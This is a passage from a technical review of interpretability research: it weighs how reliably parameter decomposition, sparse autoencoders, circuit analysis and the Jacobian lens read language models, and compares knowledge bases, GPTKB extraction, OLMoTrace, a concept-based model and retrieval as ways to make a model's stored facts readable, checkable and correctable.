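A matrix can be split into such subcomponents in endless ways. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible for each token. A separate network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each subcomponent is at each position. The training procedure switches off unnecessary subcomponents, fully or partly, and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions.

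The program has to try removing many combinations of subcomponents, both random ones and those it finds do the most damage, because the subcomponents' effects can cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the logit of "Berlin" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly treat both as unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 Small. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. This produced about 10,000 subcomponents that were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

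One case study concerns the difference between sentences such as "It is raining" and "There is a problem", in which "it" and "there" serve as the subject without referring to anything. In the second layer, a subcomponent of the matrix that produces attention queries responds to certain linking verbs, such as forms of "to be". It interacts with a subcomponent of the matrix that produces keys to detect "it" followed by one of these verbs. Another subcomponent of the key matrix has largely the same function. Subcomponents like these usually span several attention heads, so examining each head separately would split up the computation.

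This explains a piece of grammar in terms of particular parameters, which a probe or an SAE does not do. The other case studies cover the choice of a gendered possessive pronoun and the closing of brackets. They do not identify the parameters for a fact such as (Germany, capital, Berlin).

Keeping only the 205 subcomponents per position that were rated as at all necessary also leaves out part of what the model does. The original model had an average loss of 2.71 on new text, and the sum of all the subcomponents had a loss of 2.72. With only the necessary subcomponents, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation.

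It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. To test whether the subcomponents were interpretable, they gave a language model four texts that activated one subcomponent and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It succeeded 62% of the time on subcomponents from their own method, which ties each subcomponent to a feature in the model's activations. They also used their method on one matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed nearly all the matrices of their small model together, but this comparison covers only single matrices, so it does not show how either method would perform on a whole large model.

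## How far can the tools for reading them be trusted?

Readers can usually find something in common among the texts that activate a direction most strongly, so a plausible label is weak evidence that the direction matches a feature the model uses. A better test is to compare the tool with one that cannot have found anything. Hewitt and Liang did this for syntactic probes by assigning words random classes. Researchers have since made similar comparisons for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

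### When the true features are known

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four common SAE designs with matching settings of 3,200 directions and about 20 active at a time.

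They measured how well each SAE reproduced the activations by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction ÷ variance of the activations)

They also looked for the learned direction closest to each true feature, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these designs matched only three of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions per activation, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%.

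Nearly all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. Under the formula that sets the frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rest. This seriously limits the search for stored facts, because most facts are relevant to very few texts.

Frequency cannot explain the result when the features are equally common. In that case, the dictionary is probably so large for a 100-dimensional space that 20 wrong directions can together approximate almost any activation fairly well. The artificial features are also packed more tightly than in the main experiment on a real model, which had 160 active directions in 2,304 dimensions. But TopK solved the problem despite these conditions.

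### Partly random autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could not learn freely. An SAE's encoder decides how active each direction is, and its decoder holds the directions. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
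- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that determine which texts activate each direction are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from ordinary training, in which one SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the steps, although most of its directions had hardly moved. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

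The main experiment used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 directions. Besides explained variance, it included three tests. For interpretability, a language model describes a direction from the texts that activate it most, and a second one uses the description to guess which of 100 texts activate it. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from the activity of one direction. In causal editing, the SAE has to change one attribute and preserve others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The table gives results for the design called BatchTopK:

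| Version | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieves the best baseline score on all three tests. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of directions scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

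Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing test, so random directions keep 0.19 of the trained SAE's 0.22 advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of directions, some will match a concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. The frozen directions in the table still carried some information about the data, though, because the researchers drew them to match the overall spread of real activations.

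The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random, because its SAE can still learn a good deal about the model's features. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can also reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 limit to 0.31. This change lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

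Some of the near-ties on causal editing also mean little. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder version failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing score of 0.50. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. The editing score is the average of two parts, changing the chosen attribute and preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, only slightly below the trained SAE's score.

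Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons does not show that the methods are equally good.

These results are stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs. If random directions score 0.69, a score of 0.72 is poor evidence that a trained SAE has found the model's features. The SAE may still have found some of them, and the test may be unable to detect the difference. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves. The experiment with artificial data is more direct evidence against SAEs, at least for three of the designs.

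### Are the benchmarks reliable?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. It repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and, where possible, used artificial data to compare the scores with the SAEs' true quality.

Two measures failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example because all the doctors in its training data were men. It measures how much of this bias disappears when the SAE directions linked to gender are switched off. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether switching off the directions for one category, such as a profession, harms the classifier for that category more than the others. With 500 directions switched off, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training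 made them worse. With the usual ten, the first measure ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The second had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true features.

Sparse probing did better, but it hardly distinguishes good SAEs from very good ones. In one version of the test on artificial data, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable measure was a form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin could not check the tests of interpretability and causal editing against the truth, because they need real text or a real language model.

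Small differences in score are also unreliable. For the standard sparse probing test with one direction, Chanin calculates that two scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be trustworthy. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which lowers the threshold. When Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, a different variant scored best on several measures for each seed. A researcher who ran such a test once could easily adopt a change that made no real difference.

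### Different features from the same activations

Chanin cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that two SAEs that differ only in their random seed share only about 30% of their features. The other 70% could still be real. If a model had 100,000 real features and each SAE found a random 30,000 of them, two SAEs would share about 9,000, or 30% of what each found. But a researcher who finds no direction for a concept in one SAE cannot conclude that the model lacks it.

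The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Suppose a model represents Germany as (1, 0) and football as (0, 1), and a text about German football produces (1, 1). An SAE with two directions can reconstruct this exactly, with a total activity of 2. A larger SAE could add a direction for German football, (0.71, 0.71), and reconstruct the same activation with a total activity of 1.41. Training penalises activity, so the larger SAE will contain a feature for German football even if the model always handles the two topics separately.

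The features even depend on how the activations are scaled. A model's final matrix stretches some directions more than others as it computes the logits. If it stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, equal errors in the two count in a ratio of 10,000 to 1 when an SAE learns from the logits. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained SAEs on artificial data in stretched and unstretched form. Both forms contained the same information, and each could be converted into the other. The table shows the average similarity between the learned directions and the true ones:

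| Where the true features were combined | SAE trained on stretched data | SAE trained on unstretched data |
|---|---|---|
| In the unstretched space | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| In the stretched space | 0.84 | 0.48 |

SAEs did best when they learned in the space where the features had been combined. In a real language model nobody knows which space that is, so there is no obviously correct choice of space.

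### Several circuits for one behaviour

Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when other explanations fit the evidence equally well. The problem also affects circuits, the sets of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that several different circuits can account for the same behaviour.

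Suppose a model answers "Berlin" whenever its attention heads add at least 2 to that word's logit, and two heads each add 3. Either head alone is enough, so switching off one leaves the answer unchanged. A program that searches for the smallest sufficient circuit will report only one of the two heads, depending on where it starts, although the full model uses both.

Earlier results suggest that this happens in practice. Repeated searches for the heads that promote words from the prompt found different sets of heads for the same relation. Hochman and colleagues found a second path through the layers for about 80% of the facts they tested.

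Several descriptions can also fit the same component. If the test texts mention only Berlin, Hamburg and Munich, a neuron that responds to all three could represent German cities or cities with more than a million inhabitants. A text about Bonn, a smaller German city, would distinguish the two. More varied texts can therefore rule out some descriptions, but a label that fits one collection of texts may still fail on the next.

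### Checking the Jacobian lens

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its work on the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to output. It published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

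In the replication on Qwen, experiments on several languages and on misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. For questions that combine two facts, the lens found the intermediate step, but swapping the direction for the final answer always worked better than swapping the direction for the intermediate step.

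This result matters because some successful swaps have a simpler explanation. Suppose the directions for "France" and "Paris" both contain a general component for French things. Replacing "France" with another country would then push the answer towards that country's capital without the model looking up the capital in a second step. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions given to Qwen were too easy to separate the two explanations, but he is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read.

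Nanda is more doubtful about experiments that suppress a word's direction and then count how often the model mentions the idea. Suppressing the direction may simply make the model less likely to say the word. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it for suggesting hypotheses more than for confirming them.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness raise a different concern in the same collection. The lens selects directions by their influence on later words, so the selection method itself could explain why these directions seem unusually influential. The researchers want more evidence that the selected directions form a single system inside the model, though they do not consider the main findings trivial. They also point out that the vocabulary can have separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", so counting active words can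 overstate the number of active concepts.

### Is the search for mechanisms misguided?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its internal components and their interactions. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author reject this goal in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules.

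They also argue that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph of explanation at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much smaller model would have been enough. This argument is strong for stored facts, because millions of birthplaces that do not follow from one another have no short description. It rules out a short and complete account of a model, but a paragraph could still describe one of the model's procedures, such as how it looks up a birthplace.

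Short accounts may still leave out exceptions, and Hendrycks and his co-author point out that the risks often lie in those exceptions. In factual recall, the name "Windows Media Player" is a harmless exception to the rule that the last token of a name matters most.

They also argue from the field's poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, barely changed in a 2020 experiment when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern responded to different sentences when researchers changed the dataset. In one test, SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025. Chanin cites other comparisons in which ordinary classifiers beat SAE-based ones and prompting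 steered a model's behaviour better than SAEs did.

Hendrycks and his co-author conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They recommend representation engineering, which starts with patterns across many neurons that correspond to a general property, such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them. Their commentary mentions work on this approach by their own side, so it is not a neutral comparison. A pattern identified with honesty needs the same checks as an SAE feature, because it may track something that merely accompanies honesty in the test examples.

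The Jacobian lens appeared a year later and does not clearly refute them. Nanda distinguishes methods that find the variables in a model's computation from methods that find the algorithm that uses those variables, and puts the lens in the first group. It can show an unstated intermediate step such as "spider", but it shows little about how the model got there. In that respect it is closer to representation engineering than to a full account of a mechanism.

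In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the search for mechanisms by arguing that researchers have something definite to discover. In their view, a network that handles new cases well must have learned some of the structure in its training data, and its internal steps are already an implicit explanation of its answers. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

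This distinction helps with the two heads that both produce "Berlin". A circuit with only one of them gives the right answer, but it does not match the activations of a model that uses both. But the definition requires a close match without saying how close. The soft-frozen SAE reproduced 79% of the variance with directions that stayed near their random starting points, so even the wrong parts can produce a fairly close match.

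Ayonrinde and Jaburi's defence also depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They say the project is intractable without it. They accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. The conjecture may therefore cover how a model retrieves facts and applies grammar, but it gives no reason to expect a simple explanation of why each fact has the parameters it does.

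In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) treat failures like those of SAEs as technical problems that researchers have yet to solve.

### Which disagreements can experiments settle?

To test whether a new SAE design finds more than chance, Korznikov and colleagues propose training the three baselines alongside every new design, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap between the design and the baselines on each test. A large, stable gap would be better evidence than a high score alone, provided that the test tracks the true features on artificial data, which some current tests do not.

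Experiments can also compare mechanistic explanations with simpler methods. For example, one group could predict a model's answers to unusual prompts using a proposed circuit, and another using only a classifier or the model's earlier answers. If the circuit gave better predictions, particularly for exceptions, the claim that such explanations are useless would be wrong. If it repeatedly failed to do so, Hendrycks and his co-author would have a stronger case for moving resources elsewhere.

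The conjecture that people can understand what networks learn is harder to test. Each learned algorithm that researchers explain supports it, but failing to explain one cannot refute it, because a better method might succeed later. Other parts of the dispute are not empirical. Experiments can measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers, but researchers have to decide how much is enough for their purpose and how many exceptions they can accept.

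## What is lost when knowledge has no readable form?

People often want to list stored facts, find the source of one, correct it, and check that it agrees with the others. A knowledge base, which stores facts as triples, allows all four. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) argue that a language model cannot replace a knowledge base.

### One fact in two forms

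The mathematician Alan Turing died in Wilmslow, a town in north-west England. Razniewski and colleagues gave the prompt "Alan Turing died in the town of" to GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, and its top prediction was "Warrington". The table compares what a person can do with this fact in each form:

| Operation | Knowledge base | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| List | A query returns every stored fact about Turing. | The model gives every possible completion some probability, so nothing separates stored facts from guesses. |
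| Find the source | The entry can include a reference to a document. | The answer has no link to any training text. |
| Correct | An editor replaces "Warrington" with "Wilmslow". | No parameter has a label that marks it as the one to change. |
| Check agreement | One triple answers both "Where did Turing die?" and "Who died in Wilmslow?" | The model computes the two answers separately, and they may conflict. |

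Razniewski and colleagues argue for the first three differences and mention inconsistency only in passing. They suggest GPT-3's error might come from reports about a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near Turing's birthplace. But nothing in the output confirms this, so an engineer would not know which text to remove from the training data. Editing the parameters might change the answer, but such edits often leave related facts wrong.

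Without a list, it is also hard to tell when there is no fact to find. Wikidata explicitly records that Turing had no spouse. GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington", which it gave a probability of 21%.

Knowledge bases also have weaknesses. The major ones don't record who a person's colleagues were, whereas GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's. A database can also repeat the error "Warrington" in every relevant entry and still pass any check that its entries agree. Razniewski and colleagues therefore propose using a language model to help maintain knowledge bases, by rejecting candidate facts that the model gives too little support. This is risky, because in the Turing example GPT-3 would have supported the wrong town over the right one.

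Newer models may well answer "Wilmslow". A correct answer would still come without a source, and the user would have to check it elsewhere.

### Writing the knowledge out

One way to put a model's knowledge into readable form is to question the model systematically and store its answers as triples. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, had GPT-3 write commonsense statements about causes and effects, and trained a second model to filter out poor ones. They report that the result surpassed the human-written collection ATOMIC in quantity, quality and diversity. *CAR* (2023) later trained question-answering models on each collection, and those trained only on the larger, machine-written one did no better than those trained on ATOMIC.

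GPTKB, a series of knowledge bases that Razniewski helped to build, covers facts such as Turing's place of death, which a collection of common sense would not include. A program first prompts a model for triples about one subject, the engineer Vannevar Bush. The model then identifies the named people, places and things among the objects of those triples, and the program prompts it for triples about each of them. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, in which this procedure reached Turing in two steps.

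*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with a stronger model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) added a step to distinguish things that share a name. The accuracy figures for v1.5 come from *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025).

| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Cost | True | False |
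|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 31% | 7% |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,000 | 75% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 94.5% | 2% |

The remaining triples were plausible or implausible, but the judges found no clear evidence for or against them. They made up 62% of the sample from the first version, so the 31% figure is weak evidence of how many of its triples are correct.

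The rise from 75% to 94.5% also exaggerates the improvement. For version 1.5, a language model judged each triple from a few search results. For version 2.0, people judged 200 triples and could read a description of each subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that a language model rated 92.8% of a larger sample as true when given the same descriptions, but only 80% without them. The earlier versions identified subjects by name alone, so 80% is the fairer figure to compare with 75%. Even if only 2% of the triples in version 2.0 are false, the database contains about 770,000 unmarked errors.

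Writing the facts out makes some questions much easier to answer. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knows, they got no useful answer. A query on GPTKB v1.5 returns a count of 1,200,692, which includes some duplicates.

A readable form also exposes inconsistencies between facts. If one person is married to another, the reverse must also be true. In the first GPTKB, only about 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples had a matching triple in the other direction, and in v1.5 the share was 16%. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 again for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right name in 9% of cases, no name in 13%, and a wrong name in the rest.

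They conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. However, the test required the model to produce names, and a model could know that marriage is symmetric and still fail to recall an obscure person's spouse. Some of the original triples may also have been false, in which case there would be no correct counterpart to find.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the triples in GPTKB 2.0 have no references. Its website shows which earlier triple led to each entity and how the program decided whether the entity was new. It would show how the program got from Vannevar Bush to Turing, but not where GPT-5.1 learned Turing's place of death. Correcting the entry would change only the database. GPT-5.1 would still give its old answer, so the database would no longer accurately record what the model outputs.

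### Would a second list be the same?

A query on a knowledge base returns the same list every time. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether this is also true of lists extracted from a model. They restricted the extraction to ancient Babylon and ran it ten times on GPT-4.1-mini, with the same starting subject and random token sampling turned off. Every run ended on its own, with about 1,670 entities on average.

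They compared pairs of runs by their Jaccard similarity, the number of names in both lists divided by the number in either. The average was 0.33, which means that two lists of 1,670 names would share about 830, or half of each list. Similarity was higher for well-known entities (0.51) than for those missing from Wikidata (0.22).

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is consistent but that its wording varies. Their figures only modestly support this. When they also accepted names with nearly the same meaning, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", the share with a match rose only from about 50% to 58%. Their strict threshold for a match may have missed some rewordings, but many of the differences probably come from the model naming different things.

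Two of the five other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, finished in about an hour, but the other three were still running after 96 hours. By then, Llama 4 Scout had listed about 440,000 entities, and Giordano and Razniewski judged most of its triples to be invented. Its list for ancient Babylon included Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Extraction can produce a large and useful sample of a model's answers, but it can miss facts that are in the parameters and include guesses made in response to the question.

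### Matching an answer to training text

If developers publish their training data, a program can search it for the words of a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, the largest of which was trained on about 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest passages of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing those with the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents that contain each passage.

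Searching trillions of tokens one by one would be too slow, so the developers prepared an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. The program can then find a passage in a few steps, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not proof of what caused the answer, or evidence that the answer is true. Suppose an OLMo model wrote that Turing died in Warrington. A search for "died in Warrington" might return obituaries of other people. If a page about the plaque at Warrington Crescent had caused the error, the search could miss it, because that page might not contain that phrase.

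A correct answer poses a different problem, because many pages may match it. The sentence "Turing died in Wilmslow" may appear on hundreds of pages. To test whether one page caused the answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without that page and see whether the probability of "Wilmslow" fell. It would probably stay almost the same, since the other pages contain the same fact. The pages could together cause the answer even though no single page is necessary.

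Retraining a large model for every document is impractical. Other methods estimate a document's influence from the training calculations, but Liu and colleagues consider that the classical ones require too much computation for trillions of tokens. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to generate a fact. But the benchmark it uses tests whether a method finds texts that express the same fact, which is easier to verify but does not establish the cause.

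Exact matching also depends on wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at ranking the true source first, because every new name interrupts the match. Rewording a sentence about Turing could cause the same problem.

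OLMoTrace gives users documents to inspect, which is more than most models offer. It works only when the operator has the full training data, and it does not correct anything it finds.

### Building a model with named concepts

The methods described so far leave the model as it is. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, changed the training so that part of the model would be readable from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens. They first built a list of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then had a program label more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

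A concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the matrix that produces the logits. It splits the final vector into parts that add up exactly, so each logit is also a sum:

logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The unnamed concepts are directions that the model learns without labels, and the residual is whatever neither the named nor the unnamed concepts capture. During training, the model learns to predict both the missing tokens and which named concepts apply to a text. Each concept is a direction that the model uses to compute its output, so a user can strengthen or suppress the concept.

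An invented example shows why an exact sum may still not explain a fact:

| Contribution to the logit | Wilmslow | Warrington |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, such as "English towns" | 5 | 5 |
| Unnamed concepts and residual | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

The named concepts explain why the model predicts an English town, but the choice of Wilmslow comes entirely from the parts without names. In a real model, the named concepts could also favour one town, but 33,000 concepts cannot include a separate one for each of millions of facts. If there were a concept for Warrington, suppressing it would stop the error about Turing but also affect correct sentences about the town.

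Madsen and colleagues report that in larger models, more of the prediction goes through concepts and less through the residual. But the module makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The layers before it, which have to retrieve the fact about Turing, are those of an ordinary transformer, and the sum does not show how they retrieve it. The model can also identify training data for an answer, but it does this by retrieving similar texts, and similarity does not prove that a text caused the answer any more than a verbatim match does.

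The loss of accuracy appears to be moderate. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Part of this gap is probably due to the smaller amount of training rather than the concept module. In a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module on equal amounts of computation. They report that models with the module performed slightly worse, and that the difference did not grow over a thousandfold range of computation. It is unknown whether this holds for much larger models.

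### Putting the fact in the prompt

The last response is to stop relying on the parameters for facts. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If one of them states that Turing died in Wilmslow, a user can read the document and check the claim. An editor can correct a wrong document without changing the model, and can search the whole collection for contradictions.

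All of this applies only to the documents, not to what the model has stored. If the search fails to find the right page, a model that has learned "Warrington" may still give that answer. The search may also return the page about Warrington Crescent, and unhelpful passages can cause a model to get an answer wrong that it would otherwise get right. When two documents disagree, the user cannot see why the model's answer follows one rather than the other.

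Even a correct answer does not show that the model used the document. If the document and the parameters both favour "Wilmslow", the output is the same whichever the model relied on. We can test this by changing the town in the document to Macclesfield and asking again. If the answer changes to "Macclesfield", the model was relying on the document, at least for this prompt. If it stays "Wilmslow", the document had little influence on the answer. Asking the model to cite its source does not replace this test, because the model generates the citation in the same way as the rest of its answer.
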